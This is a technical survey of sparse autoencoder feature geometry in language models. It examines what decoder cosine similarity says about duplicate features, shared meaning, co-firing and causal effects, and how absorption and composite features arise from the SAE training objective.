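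Zhang and Wang's main example of sharding is a pair of features in a 65,536-feature TopK SAE trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose" and the ending *'s*. Their decoder similarity is 0.74 and their encoder similarity is 0.21. In 192 passages from Wikipedia, the article feature fired 316 times, the possessive feature 57 times, and both together 7 times.

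The researchers then tested whether the two directions have the same effect on the model. They wrote 20 prompts that stop just before a noun, such as "His ultimate" and "The organization has one clear", and discarded two on which the possessive feature was already active. At the last token of each remaining prompt, they added one of the two directions, scaled to 5% of the typical length of an activation vector, and ran the rest of the model. They measured the change in the logit of "aim", the model's raw score for that word coming next.

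| Direction added | Average change in logit | Prompts with an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Article feature | +0.556 | 15 of 18 |
| Possessive feature | +0.611 | 16 of 18 |

The two directions also had similar effects across the prompts. The 18 changes from one direction have a cosine of 0.943 with the 18 from the other. This is partly because most changes are positive, but two unrelated lists with as many positive values would typically reach only about 0.5. For comparison, Zhang and Wang added the directions of two other features with similar firing counts, each with a cosine below 0.1 to its counterpart. The determiner features raised the logit by 0.47 more on average than these did (95% interval 0.35–0.60).

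The experiment is good evidence that the two directions have a common effect on this word, but much weaker evidence that the features are one concept split in two. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.74 share a large component, so they should have similar effects. If the model's response were linear, the component that the possessive direction shares with the article direction would raise the logit by 0.74 × 0.556 = 0.41, about two thirds of the increase that the possessive direction produced. The control directions had almost no overlap with the article direction. A stricter control would use pairs of features that are equally close but fire together, or random directions with a cosine of 0.74 to the article feature.

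The outcome also covers only one word, "aim", which the researchers chose after an exploratory search. The two directions could affect thousands of other words differently. A higher logit doesn't guarantee that "aim" became more likely, because the logits of other nouns may have risen too.

At least three other readings remain possible:

- The features may be split siblings. Articles and possessives are recognised subtypes of determiners, so the division isn't arbitrary in the way that dividing colour by gendered language would be.
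- They may be composites that share a component for "a noun is coming" and differ in the rest. At a cosine of 0.74, 45% of each direction's squared length lies outside the other, and the experiment didn't test what that part does. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that an expected noun phrase fits the contexts of both features.
- One may have absorbed cases from a more general determiner feature. The firing counts for two features can't rule this out.

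The two features also fire together seven times. If all the passages were full length, they would contain 24,576 tokens, and two independent features with these counts would fire together 0.7 times, about a tenth as often. The pair meets the numerical criteria for sharding, but "two kinds of determiner with similar consequences for the next word" describes it at least as well as "one concept in two pieces".

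A close pair may also belong to a larger cluster. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that clusters of close directions often share a space of a few dimensions, which an ordinary SAE splits among features that fire separately. It counted how many dimensions account for 80% of the variance in each cluster. The median cluster had 1.67 features per dimension in an SAE for Mistral 7B and 2.18 in one for GPT-2. This evidence is modest, since the 80% cut-off alone would give about 1.25 for perpendicular directions. If a pair belongs to such a cluster, studying the whole cluster makes more sense than deciding whether the two features are duplicates.

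### Whether to merge, keep or group

These measurements suggest a procedure for deciding what to do with a pair:

1. Remove features that never fire. List pairs whose cosine is well above what random directions would give, and list strongly negative ones separately.
2. Count firings by token until the rarer feature has fired at least a hundred times across many documents, then calculate both containments.
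3. If both containments are at least 0.8, calculate what merging would lose. Merge the pair if the loss is small compared with the SAE's existing error, and otherwise keep both.
4. If only one containment is high, keep both features and record them as parent and child.
5. If the features fire separately or overlap partly, read their contexts. Group them if they share a concept, and leave them apart if they don't.
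6. If they are opposite halves of one quantity, treat them as a single feature with positive and negative values, $f_i - f_j$.

The minimum of 100 firings in step 2 is a judgement call. With the minimum of 20 that Zhang and Wang used, a feature that fired only 20 times could reach a containment of 0.2 through four chance co-activations.

For step 3, suppose we replace two features that have a cosine of $s$ with one whose direction lies midway between theirs. Even with the best possible activation, the merged feature can't reproduce the part of the original sum that is perpendicular to its direction. The average squared length of that part is

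$$\frac{1-s}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - f_j)^2\big]$$

The loss from merging two features is zero if they always fire together at equal strength, whatever the angle between them. For example, if every blue thing in a corpus were a square and every square were blue, merging "blue" and "square" would give zero loss. A small loss therefore doesn't prove that two features are duplicates, so step 1 has to come first.

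If the features never fire together, merging them loses a share $(1-s)/2$ of their combined squared activation, which is 13% for the determiner pair. A direction nearer to the more active feature loses less on average but more of the rarer feature. If both determiner features fire at similar strengths, the best single direction loses only 6% overall, but the loss is under 1% on tokens where the article feature fires and 37% where the possessive feature does. The average error can therefore be low even when nearly everything specific to the rarer feature is lost.

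Merging two features also requires a new rule for when the merged feature fires. If their encoders are nearly identical, the merged feature can use either one. But when the encoder similarity is 0.21, a single encoder is unlikely to fire on all the right tokens, so the merged feature would need both original encoders. Its activation would then no longer show whether an article or a possessive had triggered it.

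Grouping avoids these losses. The researcher leaves the SAE unchanged, sums the members' activations to detect the concept, and sets them all to zero to remove it. For shards, this recovers the general concept that no single feature represents. But grouping doesn't make the dictionary smaller, and anyone counting distinct features still has to count each group once.

Duplicates can distort other statistics too. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) measured how consistently dictionaries trained from different random starts learn the same directions. Dictionaries trained without a term that discourages similar directions scored higher, but they also contained many more duplicates. The paper concludes that duplicates can inflate the score and recommends reporting them alongside it. But it identifies duplicates by cosine alone, at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, so it probably also removes some siblings and shards.

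Merging more than two features is riskier than merging a pair, because feature A can be close to B, and B to C, when A is not close to C. Leask and colleagues swapped connected groups of features between dictionaries, but merging such a group within one dictionary is risky because a composite feature could connect the distinct features it combines. It is safer to merge only groups in which every pair passes the test, and then to measure the reconstruction error separately on the tokens where each original feature fired.

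## How well closeness predicts shared meaning and shared effect

Researchers usually look up a feature's neighbours to find features with a similar meaning or role in the model. Cosine similarity measures neither directly. Close features might have similar descriptions, fire on the same text or change the model's output in the same way. Any of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own test.

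### Descriptions of close features

Zhang and Wang tested whether closer features have more similar descriptions, using 95,206 pairs from 136 SAEs. For each feature, they collected short passages around its strongest firings (eight tokens long in the main test) and had a language model describe the feature from them. A second model converted each description into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors measured how similar their descriptions were.

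Descriptions became more similar as decoder directions became closer. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the pairs on the two measures, was 0.42 over all pairs. It was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs, with a median of about 0.43, so the result does not depend on a few unusual dictionaries. Passages of up to 64 tokens gave the same pattern.

A correlation of 0.42 means that the ranking by decoder similarity accounts for about 18% (0.42²) of the variation in the ranking by description. If both measures followed bell curves, then given two random pairs of features, the pair with the closer directions would have the more similar descriptions about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among the closest tenth of pairs by direction, about 28% would also be in the most similar tenth by description, compared with 10% by chance. Decoder similarity is therefore useful for making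 a shortlist, but anyone who copied a feature's description from its neighbour would often be wrong.

Two other results from the same test look stronger than they are. Zhang and Wang report that average description similarity rises steadily with decoder similarity, but averaging hides the scatter between pairs, which is what matters when judging a single pair. They also report a *p*-value below $10^{-10}$, but with this many independent pairs, a correlation of about 0.02 would be enough to produce it.

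The descriptions have weaknesses that could bias the correlation either way. Errors in the descriptions would make it too low. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles, with a description that mentions only Socrates. Such a feature would seem unrelated to other features for Californian cities. They also measured how well descriptions predict firing. A language model read a description and ranked three passages by how strongly the feature had fired on them (weakly, moderately or strongly). On average, it ranked all three correctly for 61.8% of questions about the quarter of features with the largest share of activation, and 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would give 16.7%, so the descriptions are informative but far from complete. If half of the variance in measured description similarity were noise, the correlation with true similarity would be $0.42/\sqrt{0.5}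 \approx 0.59$.

On the other hand, the correlation could be too high as a measure of shared meaning, because the descriptions are based on the passages where features fire. If two features fire on the same tokens, the describing model receives almost the same passages for both, so their descriptions will match. Close pairs fire together far more often than distant ones, so some of the correlation probably comes from joint firing. Repeating the test on pairs that never fire together would show how much of the correlation remains.

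### Neighbours by direction and neighbours by description

A correlation over many pairs can be positive while a feature's nearest neighbours by direction and by description are mostly different features. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, give examples from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They were studying how much of the preceding text a feature depends on. For a token on which the feature fires, let $g_t$ be the squared length of the gradient of its activation with respect to the input vector of token $t$. This measures how strongly a small change to that token would affect the feature. The feature's nonlocality is the entropy of these influences:

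$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t, \qquad p_t = \frac{g_t}{\sum_{t'} g_{t'}}$$

Lin and colleagues average this over 32 strong firings, using the last 128 tokens each time. A feature that depends on one token has a nonlocality of 0 bits, and one that depends equally on eight tokens has 3 bits.

They chose six features across the range and listed the nearest neighbours of each, first by decoder similarity and then by the similarity of machine-written descriptions. The table gives three of the six, with nonlocality in bits:

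| Feature | Near by decoder direction | Near by description |
|---|---|---|
| The name "Robert" (0.98) | "Robert" (1.00), "once" (1.50), smoking and health (1.81) | "Robert" (1.00), people's names (3.62), people's names (4.76) |
| Quality and suitability (1.50) | Improvement (1.40), "best" (1.53), approval (1.55) | Quality control (3.93), suitability (4.07), choosing products (4.52) |
| Uncertainty (5.09) | Disappointment (3.58), medical procedures (5.30), invitations to take part (5.41) | Possible outcomes (1.44), uncertainty (3.20), uncertainty (3.36) |

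Only the second "Robert" feature appears in both columns of its row. The neighbours by description share a topic but differ widely in how much context they use. The neighbours by direction mostly use a similar amount of context, and some have no obvious topic in common. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because similar concepts can require different amounts of context. One feature for beauty might fire on the word itself, while another fires when a passage describes a beautiful scene.

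These six examples are illustrations, so they can't show how often the two kinds of neighbour differ. Some of the odd neighbours may also not be close at all. For example, the smoking feature could be near the top of the list for "Robert" with a cosine barely above chance. A fairer comparison would use only neighbours with a cosine above a threshold.

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, looked for families of features that decoder similarity misses. They represented each feature as a graph of the 30 tokens that appear most often around its stronger firings, and linked tokens that repeatedly occur near each other. They compared graphs by the pattern of links and how often tokens occur together, but not by which tokens they contain. They grouped 2,048 features from a GPT-2 small SAE into ten clusters, then repeated the clustering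 with decoder directions and with plain token counts.

To score the clusters, they labelled each feature by the main type of character in its tokens, such as letters or symbols (which include punctuation and digits). The purity of a cluster is the share of its features that have its most common label:

| Basis for clustering | Overall purity | Purity of alphabetic clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | 0.754 | 0.000 |
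| Token graph | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Token counts | 0.854 | 0.749 |

The zero means that no decoder cluster had mostly alphabetic features. All ten seem to have had a symbolic majority. If so, 0.754 is just the share of symbolic features in the sample, and ten random groups would score about the same. The graph method found one alphabetic cluster, but barely half of its 161 features were alphabetic. This cluster raised the overall score by the equivalent of only about a dozen features, and it disappeared when Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues used one-way links in the graphs.

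The stronger evidence against decoder similarity in this study is that token counts, a much simpler method, separated letters from symbols well. But close features usually come in small groups, and the test's ten clusters of about 200 features each were too coarse to show them. The test also used fewer than 80,000 tokens of text generated from templates. The study shows that features with similar surface patterns need not fall into the same broad region of decoder space, but it leaves open whether close neighbours share such patterns.

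### Lobes of features that fire together

The best-known test of whether close features fire together, by Li and colleagues, works at an even broader scale. They used a Gemma 2 2B SAE at layer 12, with 16,384 features and an average of 41 active per token. They counted two features as firing together if both fired in the same 256-token block, using up to 1,024 tokens from each of 50,000 documents in the Pile, a large public collection of text. They applied spectral clustering to each of five co-occurrence scores, including simple matching and phi. The resulting groups, called lobes, depend only on firing, so a match with decoder directions would be evidence that close features tend to fire together.

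With two lobes, roughly half the features fell in a lobe for code and mathematics and the rest in a lobe for English text. With three, the English half mostly split into a lobe for short messages and dialogue, such as chat and parliamentary proceedings, and a lobe for longer scientific papers. Li and colleagues chose these labels by running another 10,000 documents and recording which lobe had the largest share of its features firing in each block. The lobes occupied visibly different areas on a t-SNE map of the decoder directions. The code-and-mathematics lobe appeared with all five measures, and phi gave the closest match to the geometry.

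Because t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, the numerical tests matter more. In the first, Li and colleagues clustered the same features by decoder similarity and compared the clusters with the lobes using adjusted mutual information, which averages 0 for unrelated groupings and is 1 for identical ones. For a baseline, they shuffled the decoder cluster labels. In the second, they trained a simple classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, and measured its accuracy on the remaining 20%. The baseline was a classifier trained on random directions. For lobes based on phi, the result was 954 standard deviations above the baseline in the first test and 74 in the second.

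These numbers rule out chance, but they do not measure how well the two groupings match. The standard deviation here is how much the baseline varies between shuffles, which is very little with thousands of features. If both methods split 16,384 features into equal halves, the adjusted mutual information for shuffled labels would have a standard deviation of about 0.00006. A result 954 standard deviations above chance would then be only about 0.06. Two groupings that agree on 64% of features would score this, compared with 50% agreement for unrelated groupings.

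The same applies to the classifier. With ten lobes of equal size and 3,277 test features, guessing would be right 10% of the time, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. A result 74 standard deviations higher would be an accuracy of 49%, which is far better than guessing but still wrong for about half of the features. The number of standard deviations also grows with the size of the dictionary. With four times as many features and the same degree of agreement, the earlier figure would be about four times as large and the classifier's about twice as large.

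The mutual information and accuracy scores are therefore better measures of strength, but Li and colleagues show them only in charts, so readers often remember only the two famous numbers. Those numbers support the claim that broad subject areas occupy different parts of decoder space, but not the claim that most features are near the features they fire with.

Even if lobes and directions matched perfectly, we would learn little about individual pairs, because each of two equal lobes contains over 8,000 features. In a separate chart more relevant to neighbour lists, Li and colleagues compared each feature's phi with its nearest decoder neighbours to its phi with a random feature. Closer neighbours had higher phi, but the difference was smaller in layer 0 than in layer 12. This may be because many early features respond to single tokens, and two similar words don't have to appear in the same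 block of text. Close directions are therefore some evidence that features fire together in the middle of this model, and weaker evidence at the start.

### How later layers change a direction

Features that respond to the most relevant text don't always have the most relevant effect. Lin and colleagues examined 25 features that an existing method selects for defending a language model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. Of these, 21 fire almost only on the first token of a prompt, and the other four respond to content. Steering the model with the 21 positional features raised the share of attacks it resisted from 51% to 91%, while a random direction of the same length gave 63%. Steering with the four content features, which someone choosing by description would probably have picked, left the share at 50%.

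To see how a feature's effect depends on its direction, consider what happens when we remove feature $i$ from one token. The activation vector changes by $-f_i d_i$. Now suppose that the remaining layers respond linearly, so that a matrix $J$ converts any change in the activation vector into a change in the logits, and that $J$ is the same for every token. The change in the logits is then $\Delta_i = -f_i\,J d_i$. We can define the causal similarity of two features as the cosine between their changes, pooled over all tokens, and it splits into two factors:

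$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_i\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_j\|^2}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}} \times \frac{J d_i \cdot J d_j}{\|J d_i\|\,\|J d_j\|}$$

The causal similarity is the activation similarity that Suvorikova and colleagues use, multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after the later layers have acted on them. If the activation similarity is 0.57, as in the earlier co-activation example, and the cosine is 0.9, the causal similarity is about 0.51.

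Decoder similarity does not appear in the formula, and it can substitute for the second factor only if $J$ roughly preserves angles. For example, the directions (0.9, 0.436) and (0.9, −0.436) have a cosine of 0.62. Their effects are identical if the later layers respond only to the first axis, but opposite if they respond only to the second.

The formula also shows why "the same effect" can mean different things. Two shards with identical directions that never fire together have a causal similarity of 0, because removing one changes the output only on tokens where the other is inactive. But adding either direction to the same prompt has the same effect. The second factor alone is therefore enough for comparing features to steer with, while comparing what they contribute to the model's ordinary output requires both factors.

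### One direction with many effects

In a real model, $J$ varies with context because later layers are nonlinear and attention combines the changed token with others from the prompt. Adding the same vector in two contexts can therefore change the logits in different ways. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using three SAEs of different designs, each with 65,536 features, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each context in which a feature fired, they ran the rest of the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without that feature, and recorded the difference in the logits. Using the reconstruction in both runs keeps the SAE's error out of the comparison.

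This gives one vector of logit changes per context. If $\Delta^{(a)}$ is the vector for context $a$, the consistency of a feature over $n$ contexts is the average cosine between its effects in different contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b} \cos\big(\Delta^{(a)}, \Delta^{(b)}\big)$$

If the later layers acted as one fixed matrix, $C$ would be 1 for every feature. Hoang and colleagues found that few features come close to having a single consistent effect.

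The pattern depended on what the features were for. Features involved in recalling a city's country more often had effects that varied within a few dimensions, though usually more than one. Features for following patterns in the prompt, such as copying a word that came after an earlier phrase, mostly had effects with no simple structure. This makes sense for copying, because a useful feature has to make a different word more likely in each prompt. The result also partly follows from how the researchers chose these features. They kept only features that fired on at least 90% of a task's examples, whatever the correct answer was, so features tied to one answer were unlikely to qualify.

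An inconsistent effect can still be important. In a task where the model had to learn from the prompt which words go with which label, removing nine features from one SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

Hoang and colleagues compared each feature with itself, but their result also affects comparisons between two features. Suppose two features have exactly the same effect in every context, but that effect varies so much between contexts that $C = 0.2$. If we measure the two features on different sets of prompts, the average cosine between their effects will also be about 0.2, and the features will look almost unrelated, so the comparison has to use the same contexts for both.

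A researcher could list a feature's neighbours by effect instead of by direction. They would add each feature's direction, scaled to the same length, at the same position in a fixed set of prompts, then rank the features by the cosine between their logit changes and those of the original feature. Zhang and Wang compared their two determiner features in a similar way, but looked at the logit of only one word. With 16,384 features and 100 prompts, the full calculation takes about 1.6 million runs of the later layers. Taking a few hundred candidates by decoder similarity and reranking them by effect would require far fewer runs, but it would miss features with similar effects and distant directions.

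Storage is less of a problem, because there is no need to keep a number for every word in the vocabulary. Logits are a fixed matrix $W$ times the model's final vector, which has only 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B. If $\delta_i$ is the change in that vector, then

$$\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j = \delta_i^\top\,(W^\top W)\,\delta_j$$

so the small vectors are enough to calculate every cosine. Hoang and colleagues use this identity for one feature in different contexts, and it works equally well for two features. It also helps to subtract the average change over all words from each $\Delta$. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but two features that did only this would have a cosine of 1.

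### Tracing features from one layer to the next

Researchers also use decoder similarity to follow a feature through a model. They train an SAE on each layer and match features whose decoder directions are similar. This method assumes that if one feature causes another in the next layer, the two have similar directions. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* tests the assumption on layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M.

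Layer 8 takes in an activation vector and adds updates to it, one of which comes from a small network called the MLP. The study looks for triples of features: a state feature active before layer 8, an update feature in the MLP's update, and a target feature active after the layer. It first uses 20 million tokens to find triples in which the state and update features together predict the target better than we would expect from each separately. It then removes the update feature's contribution on tokens where the state feature is also active, and measures how much the target's activation falls. The effect counts as strong if the fall is at least two of the target's standard deviations.

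A high cosine between the update and the target turned out to be a good sign of a causal link, but most links did not have one:

| Triples | Number | With a strong effect | Share of all strong effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 262,735 | 38,125 (14.5%) | 100% |
| Update–target cosine at least 0.5 | 5,855 | 3,876 (66.2%) | 10% |
| Update–target cosine at least 0.7 | 3,211 | 2,254 (70.2%) | 6% |

Matching the state feature to the target helps only a little. In 88.0% of the strong triples, both the state and the update had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the target, and in 62.1%, both were below 0.4.

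A feature's firing threshold alone can explain this. Suppose a target fires when the activation vector's component along its encoder exceeds 0.8, and the state and the update each contribute 0.5. Neither can activate the target alone, but together they reach 1. Removing the update turns the target off completely, although neither feature points mostly in the target's direction.

The 88% figure needs some caution. It counts triples, so an update and a target with a low cosine appear once for every state feature that accompanies them, and a few such pairs could account for many of the triples. The threshold for a strong effect may also be low. If the standard deviation covers all tokens, including the many where the target is inactive, a feature that fires at strength 5 on one token in 1,000 has a standard deviation of 0.16. A fall of 0.32, or 6% of its activation, would then count as strong.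 A related experiment suggests that the study does calculate it this way. Removing state features had a median effect on update features of 40.6 standard deviations, which would be hard to reach if inactive tokens were excluded.

The result was also weaker in a larger model, Gemma 3 4B. Between layers 21 and 22, both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of strong triples and below 0.4 in only 18.9%. Ranking candidates by the cosine between update and target recovered 68.2% of the strong triples, while ranking by the cosine between state and target recovered 13.8%. But the researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 candidates, so testing the rest could change these percentages.

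## Whether closeness comes from the model or from the training objective

Suppose two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.6, far above chance. The language model may store the two underlying features in nearby directions, in which case the SAE has recovered something about the model. Or the model's directions for them may be perpendicular, and training moved the decoder directions closer together because this lowered the SAE's loss. The cosine alone can't distinguish these explanations, but they predict different results when someone changes the loss, the dictionary size or the data.

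### What superposition leaves unexplained

Superposition explains why features overlap at all, since the model has more features than dimensions, but it doesn't explain why related features overlap more than unrelated ones. Mendel made this argument in 2024, in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. The days of the week lie on a circle in the right order, and maps of dictionaries have a great deal of structure. If superposition fully explained feature geometry, we could replace the feature directions with any other nearly perpendicular ones, keep each feature active on the same text, and get an equally useful activation space. A UMAP of the original features would then look random.

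The circle is better evidence than the UMAP maps because Engels and colleagues changed a model's answers by moving its activations around such a circle. UMAP can produce clusters even when the distances between points are nearly equal. The maps also show the SAE's directions rather than the model's. If the SAE's training loss pulls decoder directions together, a map can show structure even if the model placed its features at random.

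Mendel mentions a more sophisticated version of the superposition account that also includes the correlations between features. Later work has developed this idea.

### Words that share directions because they share texts

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied a small network whose underlying features they knew. It is an autoencoder but not a sparse one, because it compresses its input into fewer dimensions. The input lists which of 10,000 common words occur in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. The network gives each word $i$ a direction $w_i$, adds up the directions of the words that are present ($x_i = 1$), and reconstructs each word as

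$$\hat{x}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum is the interference from other words. In most of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, interference is noise that the ReLU has to remove. But interference can help when words tend to occur together. Suppose two words always appear together and share a single dimension, each with weight $1/\sqrt{2}$. Each word then supplies half of its own reconstruction and half of the other's, so both come out at 1. Their squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 for two perpendicular directions of length 1. Weight decay, a common training term that penalises large weights, therefore favours the shared arrangement.

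With 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters on a UMAP map, including verbs, names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. The months are stronger evidence because their arrangement doesn't depend on UMAP. January occurs more often with February and December than with August, and in a network with 1,000 dimensions the twelve month directions formed a circle in calendar order. "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. As network size increased, the month directions moved to right angles with each other, while Roman numerals kept an ordered arrangement for longer.

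Interference was most useful for words too rare to get a nearly independent dimension. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when the word appeared alone, but the surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the test samples that contained it. Most words may not work this way, since in a network with 800 dimensions, a decoder without a ReLU could recover only 522 words moderately well, and another 4,073 needed the ReLU.

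These directions belong to the network itself, so here closeness comes from the model. This closeness depends on words appearing in the same block of text rather than at the same token, which could explain why many close SAE features never fire together. But the network only has to reproduce its input, not predict the next token as a language model does, so it can't be used to test Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that similar predictions require similar directions.

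Prieto and colleagues also show that a model can arrange features for reasons other than correlation. They trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the cities were uncorrelated, yet linear probes recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the directions for these coordinates reduced accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing them reduced it to 22.4%. Nearby cities have similar representations because the network computes with their positions. They suggest comparing how features are arranged with how often they occur together, since a match points to correlation and a mismatch to this kind of computation.

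If correlations determine which features are close, the same pairs should be close when someone retrains the model. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports this test for small models, with ten training runs per setting. It takes the cosines between all pairs of class directions in each model, and correlates them between runs:

| Inputs | Average agreement between runs |
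|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.17–0.18 |
| Correlated in pairs | 0.25–0.47 |
| Correlated throughout | 0.80–0.92 |

Which directions end up close is mostly accidental when the inputs are uncorrelated, but the data largely determine it when the inputs are strongly correlated. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which comes from real structure in the data. In its example, features for a hand game share one subspace and features for a coin share another, perpendicular to the first.

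It is therefore plausible that some close decoder directions reflect close directions in the model. These experiments don't measure how many, because none of them involves training an SAE.

### How absorption brings directions together

Now suppose the model stores two underlying features, a parent and a child, at right angles. The parent is a general property, and the child is a specific one that occurs only when the parent does. For example, the parent could be "starts with S" and the child "is the word 'short'". Let $p$ be the parent's direction and $c$ the child's. Both directions have length 1, and both properties have strength 1.

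As with "blue square", an SAE can lower the L1 penalty from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$ on tokens where $p$ and $c$ are both present. The child's feature takes the direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, and the parent's feature fires only when $p$ occurs alone. The decoder similarity is then 0.71 between parent and child, and 0.5 between two children that have each absorbed $p$.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and proved that the loss falls steadily as absorption increases. In their proof, the child's decoder is $c + \delta p$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and the parent's activation on the child's tokens falls to $1-\delta$. The proof doesn't require decoder directions to have length 1. If we add that requirement, the L1 penalty on those tokens is

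$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which also falls all the way:

| $\delta$ | Parent's activation | L1 penalty | Parent–child cosine | Cosine between two children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Absorption leaves the reconstruction unchanged and uses no extra features, so in this simple setting nothing opposes it.

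The training loss produces this closeness, since $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular in the model. It does so only because $c$ never occurs without $p$, so the cosine still reflects a real relation between the properties, such as the word "short" starting with S. But the cosine does not show that the model represents the word and its first letter in similar directions.

The parent's encoder becomes $p - c$, which gives zero when both properties are present, while the child's encoder still points along $c$. The cosine between the two encoders is therefore −0.71, while the cosine between the decoders is +0.71. Close decoders with opposed encoders are a possible sign of absorption, although Chanin and colleagues note that encoders and decoders may differ for other reasons.

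### Absorption in toy data and in language models

Chanin and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with four perpendicular properties in 50 dimensions, using an SAE with four features. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made one property occur only alongside another, without changing how often it occurred. The SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. Since nothing else had changed, this is strong evidence that the hierarchy caused the closeness.

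In another version, the strength of the parent property varied slightly. When both properties had strength 1, the child's feature fired at 1.27 and the parent's fired weakly, at 0.22. These values match the formulas above for $\delta = 0.78$, which implies a parent–child cosine of about 0.62. The parent feature's activation fell to 0.12 when its property had strength 0.9, and to zero at 0.75. A close pair can therefore fire together on some tokens and separately on others even though a single process produced it. Absorption also weakened, but did not disappear, when the child property sometimes occurred alone.

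Removing the L1 penalty doesn't prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues found it in a BatchTopK SAE that averaged two active features per input and was trained on data with 12 properties. Their stated probabilities imply that inputs had about 2.1 properties on average. The SAE therefore had slightly too few active features to represent them all separately, and absorption freed one to represent something else.

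The researchers looked for absorption in language models using the first letter of a word, because the correct answer is always known. In one Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature fires on most words that start with S, but on "short" a feature for variants of that word fires instead. Setting the "short" feature to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. It no longer had much effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature's decoder. The "short" feature therefore carried the first-letter information in place of the "starts with S" feature, and the model was using that information.

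The angles are much wider than in the toy data. The decoder of the "short" feature has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe. The main S feature's cosine with that direction is about five times as high, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly on this word, so the two contribute similar amounts along the probe's direction. If the two features overlap only along that direction, the cosine between them is about 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.07. The nearest of 16,384 random directions would have a higher cosine than that. Under the same assumption, two word features that each absorbed the letter to this degree would have a cosine of only about $0.12^2 \approx 0.014$ with each other.

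Most of the absorbing features that Chanin and colleagues detected have a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Absorption can therefore produce close directions, but these cases wouldn't explain a pair with a cosine of 0.7, and a list of nearest neighbours would usually miss them. The first letter may be an unusual case because it is a small part of what the model represents about a word. A broader property, such as a topic, could make up more of the child's direction and bring it closer to the parent's.

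Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. It also occurred in SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, under both L1 and TopK training. The measured rates are probably too low, because Chanin and colleagues counted a case only if the main feature did not activate at all and a single other feature had by far the largest effect.

### Composites and mixtures

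Properties that often occur together can also produce close features, even when neither implies the other. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are properties with perpendicular directions, and each already has its own feature. Adding a composite feature for the two lowers the L1 penalty by the same $2 - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.59$ whenever both are present, and the composite has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each original feature. Unlike absorption, the composite takes up a dictionary slot that could go to a property with no feature yet.

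We can estimate when the composite is worth it by using the loss that Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, assign to simple properties. A property of strength 1 adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs if it has no feature, and $\lambda$ if it has one. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ occur together on a share $q$ of tokens, and that the most common property without a feature occurs on a share $r$. The composite is the better use of the place if

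$$0.59\,\lambda\,q > (1-\lambda)\,r$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, $u$ and $v$ must occur together about 15 times as often as the missing property. With $\lambda = 0.3$, four times is enough. A stronger sparsity penalty therefore favours composites, and so does a larger dictionary, because the properties that still lack a feature are rarer. This fits the view of Leask and colleagues that large dictionaries gain composites, but the calculation assumes fixed strengths, an assumption that *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* rejects.

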